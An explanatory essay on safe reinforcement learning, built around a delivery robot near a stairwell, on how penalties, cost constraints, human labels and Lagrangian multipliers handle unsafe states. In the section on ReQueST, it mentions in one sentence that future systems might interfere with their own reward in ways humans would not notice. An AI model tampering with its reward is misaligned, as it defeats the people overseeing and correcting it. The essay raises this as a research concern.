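# Does safe reinforcement learning require agents to recognise unsafe states? Penalties, constraints, human oversight and monitoring for change

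## The question: what a penalty for unsafe actions takes for granted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among its uses. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where an error can injure someone or wreck the machine.

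A common proposal is to subtract points whenever the program does something dangerous and leave the rest to learning. A common objection is that this requires something that can already tell what is dangerous, and if that exists, it is not obvious what the training adds.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the problem between an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state at each time step and selects an action. One step later, it receives a single number as a reward, and the environment is in a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been correct. The opening chapter, *Introduction*, contrasts this with supervised learning,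 in which a knowledgeable supervisor labels every training example with the right response.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return, the total reward over a run. If a task has no natural end, designers usually multiply rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … stays finite. In deployment, the policy does the job its designers trained it for, generally without further learning.

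OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching guide, distinguishes a state from an observation. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is a description that may leave things out. A robot's camera image is an observation, whereas the state includes the position and speed of every object in the building. Formulas in reinforcement learning usually show the policy acting on the state, although in practice it has only the observation. This matters for safety because if two situations produce the same observation, a policy without memory has to treat them alike, even if only one of them is dangerous.

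The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The environment provides rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, which Sutton and Barto consider much harder than determining rewards. A state with no immediate reward can have a high value because of what usually follows it, and a state with a large immediate reward can lead to disaster.

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalised as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The learner usually doesn't know p and learns from samples instead. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as external to the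 agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. Formally, then, something outside the agent decides when a penalty is due.

### A delivery robot and an open stairwell

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and can take two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but runs past an open stairwell, while the long route avoids it and earns 8. A fall ends the trip and earns 0. On the short route, the robot drifts onto the tile at the edge of the stairwell with probability 0.2, and from that tile it falls with probability 0.1, so it falls on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of short trips.

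The expected return of the short route is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8, compared with 8 for the long one. An agent that maximises reward will take the short route and fall about once in fifty trips. The agent has learned correctly, but the designers' rewards make a fall no worse than a lost delivery.

The designers may well think it is worse. For them, the bottom of the stairwell is an unsafe state, one they want the agent to enter rarely or never. Each fall is a violation, which means one entry into an unsafe state or, in other tasks, one forbidden action. A violation is a catastrophe if nobody can undo the harm, for example if the robot lands on someone. A penalty is a negative reward for a violation. In a textbook example from Sutton and Barto, a robot receives a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 if its battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue it. A flat battery is easy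 to detect, so the example doesn't show that detection could be a problem.

### Learning without doing harm on the way

The robot has to try both routes to find out which earns more reward. Every reinforcement learner needs this kind of exploration, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) explains why the standard methods are risky. Epsilon-greedy sometimes picks an action at random, and R-max treats anything the agent hasn't tried as promising. Neither takes danger into account. In an Atari game the agent loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. OpenAI's 2019 release of *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training while people work nearby.

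The problem is called safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that comes from the learning process itself, and uses self-driving cars as its real-world example. Car companies advertise that they fine-tune their algorithms on data from vehicles already on the road, so learning continues during deployment.

Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored reasonably well. In confined settings, engineers can use simple safeguards, such as putting a barrier around a robot arm or programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues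 accept that hard-coding of this sort works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that it will work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

A penalty for falling does not make the delivery robot's exploration safe. If each short trip carries a 2% risk of a fall, the chance that thirty pass without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In that case the robot's average for the short route is exactly 10, regardless of the size of the penalty. Over a hundred short trips the chance of at least one fall is about 87%. A fall does bring the penalty into the average, but only after the robot has fallen down the stairs. Wachi and colleagues similarly distinguish existing algorithms that aim for the required safety once learning has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training. A penalty applied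 only after real falls can at best achieve safety after convergence.

### The objection as an argument

With the vocabulary in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. A penalty changes the policy only if the agent receives it.
2. The agent receives it only if something detects a violation.
3. To detect a violation is to recognise an unsafe state or a forbidden action.
4. The purpose of the penalty was to teach the agent to recognise what is unsafe.
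5. So the penalty presupposes the ability that it was meant to teach.

Penalties clearly need a detector. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of stating a safe reinforcement learning problem, and each takes as given either a set of unsafe states or a cost function that scores how unsafe each action is. All seven are constrained decision processes, which limit violations instead of subtracting points for them, so constraints need a detector too. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) tries a setting in which the learner has no cost function, but the experimenters still assume an oracle, a source of correct answers, that marks which complete runs went over the safety limit.

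Building the detector also takes work. According to *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on safety through rewards alone, many designers attach arbitrary penalties to unsafe states, and specifying a separate cost function can be as hard as specifying the reward.

The objection also applies to timing, even with a perfect detector. Marchesini (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, observes that the cost is typically a yes-or-no flag, because degrees of risk are hard to quantify. The agent then has to visit many unsafe states before it learns to avoid them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make a similar complaint about model-free algorithms, which learn from trials without a model that predicts what an action will do. Such an algorithm typically has to commit some violations before it learns to avoid them,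 even though an engineer could often have named them in advance (a car on the wrong side of the road, a spike in a patient's blood glucose).

A reward model can, however, learn to recognise unsafe states that the agent has never visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) trained a reward model that classed every unsafe state in the evaluation data as unsafe, although the agent had visited none during training. The comparison methods could ask the user about an unsafe state only after their agents had visited it, which rarely happened. As a result, they did not learn about unsafe states, and their agents frequently crashed when deployed.

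The argument is weakest in its use of the word "recognise". The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in steps 3 and 4, and for the robot it is not obvious that it does. A tilt sensor that registers the robot lying on its side is enough to trigger the penalty, but it cannot keep the robot clear of the stairwell, which is what the designers want from training. Keeping clear depends on the policy, which is separate from the reward computation that uses the sensor.

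*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) describes a learner that initially treats every action as safe. After each run, it uses cost feedback to re-estimate which states are unsafe, works out which actions could lead to them, and avoids those actions where it can. The paper proves that total violations grow more slowly than the number of runs. A learner can therefore start with no recognition of danger and acquire some, provided that it gets the feedback and the early violations are tolerable. A defender of the objection will answer that both conditions are demanding. On a power grid, the designers may not be able to say what should count as a violation, and where the first violation is a catastrophe, the learner may not get another run.

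### Four things that "recognise" can mean

The least demanding meaning is labelling, where something marks a violation after it happens. For the robot, the tilt sensor could do this, or a member of staff who finds it at the bottom of the stairs and presses a button. The designers must supply the label, or appoint whoever supplies it, because it is part of the task they set. The policy need not contain anything like the label.

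In a more demanding sense, recognising an unsafe state means telling it apart from safe ones by observation. Suppose the robot's position reading is accurate only to within a metre. The edge tile and the tile beside it may then produce the same reading, in which case no number of penalties will train the policy to respond differently to them. Designers have to supply sensors whose readings differ when the danger differs, and training has to link those readings to suitable actions.

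Foreseeing a violation requires still more, because a state that is harmless in itself can make a violation unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it ends in one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and too fast to stop. In their method, the engineer lists the violations but does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the system moves. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, make the same distinction between immediate and delayed danger. A tightrope walker who loses balance may receive a reward of zero at that moment and a negative reward only on falling. The agent in their method knows from the outset which actions are immediately dangerous and has to learn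 which others lead to danger later. The delivery robot's edge tile is not irrecoverable, since the robot gets away from it nine times in ten, so foresight there means estimating a probability. Training is meant to produce this foresight in the same way as it produces estimates of value.

The last meaning is doing any of this in situations the agent has never met. Say the company moves the robot to a warehouse with a loading dock, where the drop has no banister and no steps. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly while registering high confidence. The robot is supposed to apply what it learned at the stairwell to the dock, but it can do so only with an assumption about which situations resemble each other. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause make such an assumption in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*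 (2016). Their agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and extends it to unvisited neighbours, assuming that safety varies regularly from one state to the next. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) relies on a similar continuity and also describes how it can mislead. The learned estimate can wrongly extend safety to nearby unsafe states, so that the agent continues its task just before a mistake.

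Roderick and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the safety of even the first step without some prior knowledge, such as a safe starting set or a description of how the environment behaves. Either the designers or a person the agent can ask must supply that knowledge. In the warehouse, the designers would have to decide before the robot's first trip whether a loading dock counts as similar to a stairwell.

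## Deciding what counts as unsafe and who labels it

Before the delivery robot makes its first trip in the warehouse, its designers need to label the edge of the loading dock, and everything else it should avoid, as unsafe. They can write the label as a formula or get it from people in various ways. The options differ in how much work people have to do and which mistakes go uncaught.

### A cost written by hand

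A formula is the easiest way to label steps as safe or unsafe. It computes a cost, a signal that counts violations separately from the reward, from quantities that a sensor or simulator already measures. In the driving task of *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), a step is unsafe if the car comes within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle. In the paper's robot-arm task, a step is unsafe if the end of the arm enters a spherical hazard region. An engineer decides what counts as unsafe once, when writing the rule, and a computer applies the rule at every step.

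Mistakes in a hand-written cost function come from what the engineer left out. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) argues that it is very hard to write a cost function that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake, partly because people disagree about what is unsafe. The function must also account for every nearby car and pedestrian, which can take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. The paper's own driving tasks define "too close" using only the distances ahead and to the side, so a neighbouring car that is pulling away gets the same cost as one at the same distance that is about to hit the agent's car.

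### One label for a whole run

Someone who can't write a formula for what counts as unsafe may still recognise an unsafe run. Labelling every step takes a lot of time. Giving one label to the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run, takes far less, but it doesn't show where the violation happened. Even if the recording stops at the first unsafe step, as in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, the label doesn't show which earlier decisions led to it.

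Chirra and colleagues recover a cost for each step using Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a run, the program cuts it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that taking action a in state s is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product of their p values. Fitting these products directly to the labels fails for long segments because the product of many numbers below 1 is close to zero. For example, a thousand steps at 0.99 each give about 0.00004. The gradients used for training then vanish or explode.

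RLSF does something cruder. Every step inherits the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to classify steps as if those labels were correct. Safe steps receive contradictory labels, because they occur in good and bad segments alike, whereas unsafe steps only ever receive the label "unsafe". If d_g and d_b are the frequencies with which a step occurs in safe and unsafe segments, the best estimate is

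p(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

and the learned cost is 1 wherever p is below one half.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips by the short route and falls on 20 of them, and a member of staff labels each trip as a whole. The floor at the bottom of the stairwell occurs only in trips labelled unsafe, so p = 0 and the cost is 1. The robot touches the edge tile on 200 trips, 180 of which end well, so p = 0.9 and the cost is 0. The parcel room, where every trip begins, has p = 0.98. The method has located the violation even though the labels applied only to whole trips. It correctly leaves the edge tile unmarked, because the tile is not itself a violation.

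Now suppose an untrained robot falls on 600 trips out of 1,000. The parcel room then has p = 0.4, and the learned cost treats it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expected this problem in their driving tasks, where a new policy drove so badly that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe. They used labels for single steps instead, both there and in tasks where the agent briefly touches small obstacles.

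If the evaluator never makes a mistake and every state appears in the feedback, the learned cost can be higher than the true cost but never lower. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too. This guarantee no longer holds if a human evaluator misses violations.

In Point Circle, where the agent must travel around a circle without crossing two boundaries, RLSF with one label per 500-step run achieved a return of 36.4 and committed violations on 1.9% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner that was given the true cost, achieved a return of 45.3 with violations on 0.4% of steps. RLSF reached about 80% or more of PPO-Lagrangian's performance in seven of eleven benchmark tasks. This comparison is strict because it sets RLSF's average against PPO-Lagrangian's best run. A cost learned with a simple point-shaped robot was also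 used to train a four-legged robot from scratch without further feedback, though returns were slightly lower than with the true cost.

To reduce the labelling needed, RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough states unlike those already judged. The evaluator still judged between 647 and 7,892 runs, depending on the task. The task with the most judged runs had 1,000 steps per run and a label for every step, which makes nearly 7.9 million labels. A person would need about 2,200 hours to provide them at one second each. A script with access to the true cost, rather than a person, supplied all the feedback.

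### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF assumes that the designers know how much cost to allow. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops that assumption. In its experiments, a run counts as unsafe once its total cost exceeds 25 units. The learner knows neither this limit nor which steps incur cost, only whether each run, or part of one, was safe.

The simpler model estimates a cost for every step and a limit b, and predicts that a run is safe if b is well above the total cost. But adding the same amount to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so many combinations of cost and limit fit the same labels.

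Their main method, TraCeS, avoids estimating either. After each step t it computes P_t, the probability that the run has been safe so far, and gives the step a score of P_t / P_{t−1}. If the probability stays at 0.95 for one step and then falls to 0.19, the two steps score 1 and 0.2. Multiplying a run's scores cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the probability that the whole run was safe, so one label at the end is enough to train all the scores. The agent then maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of the scores' logarithms above log 0.9. The method requires that P_t never rises, so good behaviour later in a run cannot make up for an earlier violation.

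Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated control tasks, again with a script as the labeller. It stayed within the limit on average in all twelve, while the simpler model exceeded it in several. Four of the tasks show the range of outcomes (the cost limit is 25):

| Task | True cost known: return / cost | RLSF: return / cost / labelled runs | TraCeS: return / cost / labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
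| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 / 3,244 | 43.2 / 16.2 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 / 7,479 | 17.4 / 11.3 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 / 4,349 | 2,373 / 22.4 / 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 / 15,227 | 2,211 / 24.1 / 5,735 |

TraCeS usually needed fewer labels than RLSF, but in HalfCheetah and Walker2d it used up most of the permitted cost and still earned less reward. Low and Kumar gave both methods a head start by training their models to about 95% accuracy on an existing dataset of recorded runs before the agent began to learn.

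The scores fall most sharply in the few steps after the accumulated cost passes 25, with smaller dips at other costly steps. This is reasonable because the labels depend on the total cost. But the scores would mislead a designer who wanted to know which individual actions were dangerous, since the largest drop follows whichever action happens to exhaust the allowance.

### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

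Designers can also record an expert doing the task instead of asking people to label unsafe states. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses these recordings to infer the constraints the expert was respecting. If the expert could have earned more reward by going somewhere and didn't, the method infers that something there is forbidden. As Low and Kumar point out, the demonstrations therefore have to be both safe and reward-maximising. If a courier took a longer route out of habit, for example, the robot would wrongly infer that something on the shorter route was forbidden.

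Even perfect demonstrations don't determine which rule the demonstrator is following. Suppose a human courier always takes the long route, despite knowing that the short one pays more. The short route crosses twelve tiles that the long route avoids, and sometimes the edge tile as well. A strict ban on any one of these thirteen tiles, or any combination of them, would rule out the short route, so 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 different rules explain the courier's behaviour equally well. Rules that also ban places the courier had no reason to visit would fit too. A method needs some further preference to choose among these rules, such as a preference for the smallest ban, but the smallest ban may well fall on a harmless tile at the far end of the corridor.

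If the reward is also unknown, the courier may simply dislike the noise on the short route. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* illustrates this ambiguity with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert a train to save several people at the expense of one. A conductor who minimises deaths and one who refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train act differently only when the current track has more people on it and the other track is not empty. If the training data contain no such cases, both objectives fit. More demonstrations help if they include cases in which the candidate rules lead to different actions, but an expert who is working normally may never produce one.

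Examples of bad behaviour narrow the choice. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, infer a reward and a set of costs from both positive and negative demonstrations. In one negative example, the player of a text game drinks a poisonous potion and dies. In a small text-based navigation experiment, they found fewer violations after the danger zones moved. *OSIL* (2026) similarly trains a cost model on runs marked as non-preferred, to estimate how likely each step is to be non-preferred. Both methods need someone to sort the good runs from the bad, which again means labelling whole runs.

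Demonstrations also require an expert who can do the task with the robot's body. Chirra and colleagues give the example of robotic manipulation, where demonstrations are hard to obtain because a human hand differs from a robot's gripper.

### Rules in ordinary language

A warehouse manager could tell the robot to keep a metre away from the dock. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built the HazardWorld benchmark to test agents on instructions of this kind. They paid crowd workers to write 984 constraints for a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 2,381 for a simulated robot among obstacles. Some limit how often the agent may enter a place, and others set a minimum distance. A third kind depends on what has already happened, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

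Their agent has two parts, a constraint interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the text together with the agent's view of its surroundings. For the grid world, it produces a map of the forbidden cells in view and estimates how many violations the text permits. For rules that depend on past events, it keeps a memory of where the agent has been. The policy network then chooses actions using the map and this estimate. Because the interpreter is separate, the agent can learn a new task with a different reward without relearning the rules.

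The manager's sentence defines what is unsafe, but someone or something must still connect "water" to particular cells. Yang and colleagues taught the interpreter this connection by letting a random policy move through the environment and commit violations, while the simulator supplied the correct map and limit. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but using this method in a real warehouse would mean letting a robot roll off docks at random, or having someone draw the maps by hand.

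In the grid world, the researchers trained the agent on 787 of the constraints and tested it on the remaining 197, with new maps, a changed reward and no cost signal. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The new test sentences described hazards already seen in training, so the results do not show that the interpreter could handle "keep away from the dock" if no dock had appeared in training. Yang and colleagues say that the absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

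### Judging behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* introduced ReQueST, an early attempt to label unsafe states without anything having to enter them. ReQueST first uses recorded data to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imagined runs, and a user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of neural networks learns to predict these judgements. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, the agent plans its actions using the environment model and the predicted rewards.

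ReQueST does not pick the imagined runs at random. It searches for four kinds:

- runs on which the networks disagree, because a label there is likely to change the predictions;
- runs with high predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good;
- runs with low predicted reward, which add unsafe examples that ordinary behaviour would rarely supply;
- runs unlike any that the user has already judged.

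A further term in the search favours realistic runs, and its best weight depended on the task. Realistic queries worked best in a car-racing game. In a navigation task where training and testing began in opposite corners, the search had to include positions that the agent was unlikely to reach in training. The reward model learned from these about a trap near the test corner. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

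Two simplifications made the result look better than it might in practice. Scripts stood in for the users, and the data for the environment model came from random actions, which can lead into unsafe states. According to the paper, one model can serve many later tasks, so the designers take that risk only once, and recordings of careful experts could replace the random data. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) added that the method had worked only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics, and named 3D environments as a next step.

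Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, took that step with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore thoroughly while avoiding danger. Their 15,000 runs provided the training data for a model that predicts what the agent will see next. Contractors spent another ten hours in total judging imagined video clips. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, and the curve had to go below zero near a hazard.

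The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard agent that learned by trial and error from the true rewards collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times even in its best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe behaviour by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and every fall in its training was a contractor's mistake. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the runs that contained falls, the agent was about as safe as before. It could avoid a fall it had never seen because the contractors had marked the approach to the edge as bad.

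Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers give no visible warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. They also note that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, have too few experts to provide thousands of safe runs. The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider region around it. They consider this assumption reasonable for present tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might interfere with their own reward in ways no human would notice.

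### What wrong labels do to the agent

Every source of labels makes some mistakes, and when violations are rare, even an accurate recogniser produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is unsafe, and the recogniser is right 99% of the time on safe and unsafe steps alike. In 100,000 steps, it flags 99 of the 100 unsafe ones. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, which is 999. The share of its flags that are correct is

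99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

A person who checked the flags by hand would go through about eleven for every real violation.

For training, the pattern of the errors matters more than the share of flags that are correct. If the errors are random and 1% of safe steps are flagged, an agent that passes through the same safe state a hundred times sees it flagged about once, while an unsafe state is flagged almost every time. A learned cost that follows the majority of flags for each state will get both right. Adding up the raw flags works much worse. Over 1,000 steps, a perfectly safe agent collects about ten false flags, so it would break a limit of five however carefully it behaved. Labelling whole runs works worst. If a run counts as unsafe whenever any of its 1,000 steps is flagged, a safe run has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 1 in 23,000, so practically every run gets the same label and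 the agent can't learn from it.

However, errors are often systematic. A neural network that mistakes a corridor's polished floor for a drop will probably do so every time. The agent then learns to avoid the corridor, so it collects no feedback there to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop caused the overcautious policies they saw when their program kept only recent feedback. They argue that a missed danger is easier to correct during training because the agent goes there and the evaluator sees it. But the agent must commit a violation before the error can be corrected, and correction stops when the evaluator stops watching.

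Missed dangers also do more harm than their average frequency suggests, because an agent that maximises reward does not visit all states equally often. If the recogniser misses one unsafe shortcut in a hundred, and that shortcut gives the most reward, the agent will take it on every trip. The comparison methods in the ReQueST navigation task made a similar error. Their reward models had been trained only on the area around the goal, and they rated it as good to continue past the goal, up and to the right, towards the trap. ReQueST searches for runs with high predicted reward, which shows the user such errors before the agent can act on them.

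## Setting the penalty or the constraint

Even if the tilt sensor registers every fall correctly, the delivery robot's designers have to decide how much a fall should count. They can subtract a fixed number of points for each fall, or set a limit on falls and let the training procedure find how many points to subtract.

### How large a penalty must be

If a fall costs P points, a short trip earns 10 with probability 0.98 and −P with probability 0.02. Its expected return is

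0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × P = 9.8 − 0.02P,

compared with 8 for the long route. The two are equal at P = 90. With a penalty of 50, the short route is still worth 8.8, so a robot that maximises reward takes it on every trip and falls 20 times in 1,000, just as it would with no penalty at all. With a penalty of 91, it takes the long route and never falls. The threshold depends on a risk that the designers may not know. If the short route led to a fall on only 0.2% of trips, the penalty would have to exceed 990.

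Setting a huge penalty to be safe can stop the robot from learning its job, because the penalty also applies while the robot is still unskilled. Suppose it can't steer yet and falls on six trips in ten, whichever route it sets out on. A short trip is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6P on average, which is below zero for any penalty P above about 6.7, whereas staying in the parcel room earns 0. Even with a penalty of 91, which is barely enough for the trained robot, the untrained robot learns to stay where it is and so gets no practice at steering.

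*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that a penalty can be too weak or too strong in Ant-Circle, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the agent maximised reward but violated the safety constraint by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

Large penalties also make the training signal noisy. With a penalty of 10,000, the average return of a hundred short trips is 10 if none ends in a fall and about −90 if one does, so each update depends mostly on whether the batch contains a fall. *CSPO* (2026) lists this variance and excessive caution among the usual drawbacks of penalty methods. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) therefore recommends the smallest sufficient penalty, even though in theory any larger one also works.

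The penalty also has to grow if the violation comes long after the mistake that caused it, because discounting shrinks whatever lies in the future. Thomas and colleagues analyse the case in which every action has a certain outcome, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses P points at every later step. If a mistake leads to the unsafe state within H steps, the agent can at best collect the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the losses begin. A safe action guarantees at least the minimum reward r_min for ever. The safe action is worth more if

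P > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when the violation follows within 10 steps, but the penalty has to be about 151 when the violation can take 500 steps. Designers who use this formula need to know the longest possible delay before a violation.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* calculates a sufficient penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to finish, across all policies and starting states. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their probabilities of finishing safely differ most. The controllability C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

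A riskier policy can at best earn the highest reward instead of the lowest on each of D steps, so it gains at most (R_max − R_min) × D. It also raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C. The expected penalty outweighs the gain if the penalty is larger than

(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

*ROSARL* calls this the Minmax penalty. According to its theorem, the optimal policy under any larger penalty makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as the environment allows, whatever the task rewards are within the range.

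The robot's trip can be treated as a single step with a reward between 0 and 10. The two routes differ by 0.02 in the probability of a fall, so the Minmax penalty is 10 × 1 / 0.02 = 500. This is more than five times what the robot needs, because the formula also covers rewards that the designers haven't chosen. If the long route earned 0 instead of 8, for example, the penalty would have to exceed 490. A penalty of 91 already keeps the robot away from the stairwell, so the theorem's other claim, that any penalty below the Minmax penalty gives an unsafe policy for every set of task rewards, can't be true in general.

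The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that unsafe states end the run, and that all of them are equally bad. *ROSARL* acknowledges that designers may want to treat breaking a vase as less serious than hitting a baby.

Calculating D and C exactly would mean examining every policy, so the practical algorithm tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. This amounts to setting C to 1, which is correct if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe ending. For the robot, the difference is about 10, which leaves the short route worth 9.6. According to *ROSARL*, the penalty in a random environment will rise after each accident because the value estimates drop. But at a penalty of 10, even the edge tile is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so only an unlucky series of falls would push the lowest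 estimate below zero. The robot would probably keep falling on 2% of its trips.

The experiments were more favourable. In a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew as the environment became more random. Another experiment used a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simple robot drives to a goal and any collision ends the run. An ordinary learner and two constrained ones, both with a cost limit of zero, had relatively high failure rates. The Minmax agent failed far less often but earned lower returns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as an addition to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no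 new settings to tune.

### Limiting the cost instead

Designers may find it easier to decide how many falls they would accept than how many points a fall is worth. A constrained Markov decision process lets them do this. It adds a cost function and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

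maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the designers accept 5 falls per 1,000 deliveries, so d = 0.005. If the robot takes the short route on a share q of its trips, its expected cost is 0.02q, so q can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the short route on a quarter of trips, chosen at random, and the long route on the rest. Its return is 0.25 × 9.8 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.45. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) constructs a two-state problem in which the only optimal policy is also a random mixture.

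Most learning algorithms can't handle the limit directly. The Lagrangian method, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often the most practical approach, turns it into a penalty that changes during training. The agent maximises

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so standard algorithms can solve it. After each batch of experience, the training procedure updates the price with a step size η:

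λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)).

The penalty multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust to each new value.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and is updated after every batch of 1,000 trips, with η set to 1,000. Each batch on the short route exceeds the limit by 0.015 on average, which adds 15 to λ. After six batches and about 120 falls, λ reaches 90, the threshold from the penalty calculation. One more batch on the short route raises λ to 105, and the robot switches to the long route. Each batch there is 0.005 below the limit and lowers λ by 5. After three such batches, λ is back at 90 and the robot returns to the short route.

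The robot therefore takes the short route in one batch out of four, and its long-run average is exactly 5 falls per 1,000 trips. But in any one batch, its policy causes either 20 falls per 1,000 trips or none. If designers stop training while the robot is using the short route, they will deploy the policy that causes 20.

### Oscillation and tuning

Multipliers don't always swing like this. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) uses the same update for a ride-hailing system with a limit on service failures. λ started near zero, rose while the policy exceeded the limit, then settled into a narrow range. Much of the work published in 2026 nevertheless aims to stabilise the multiplier.

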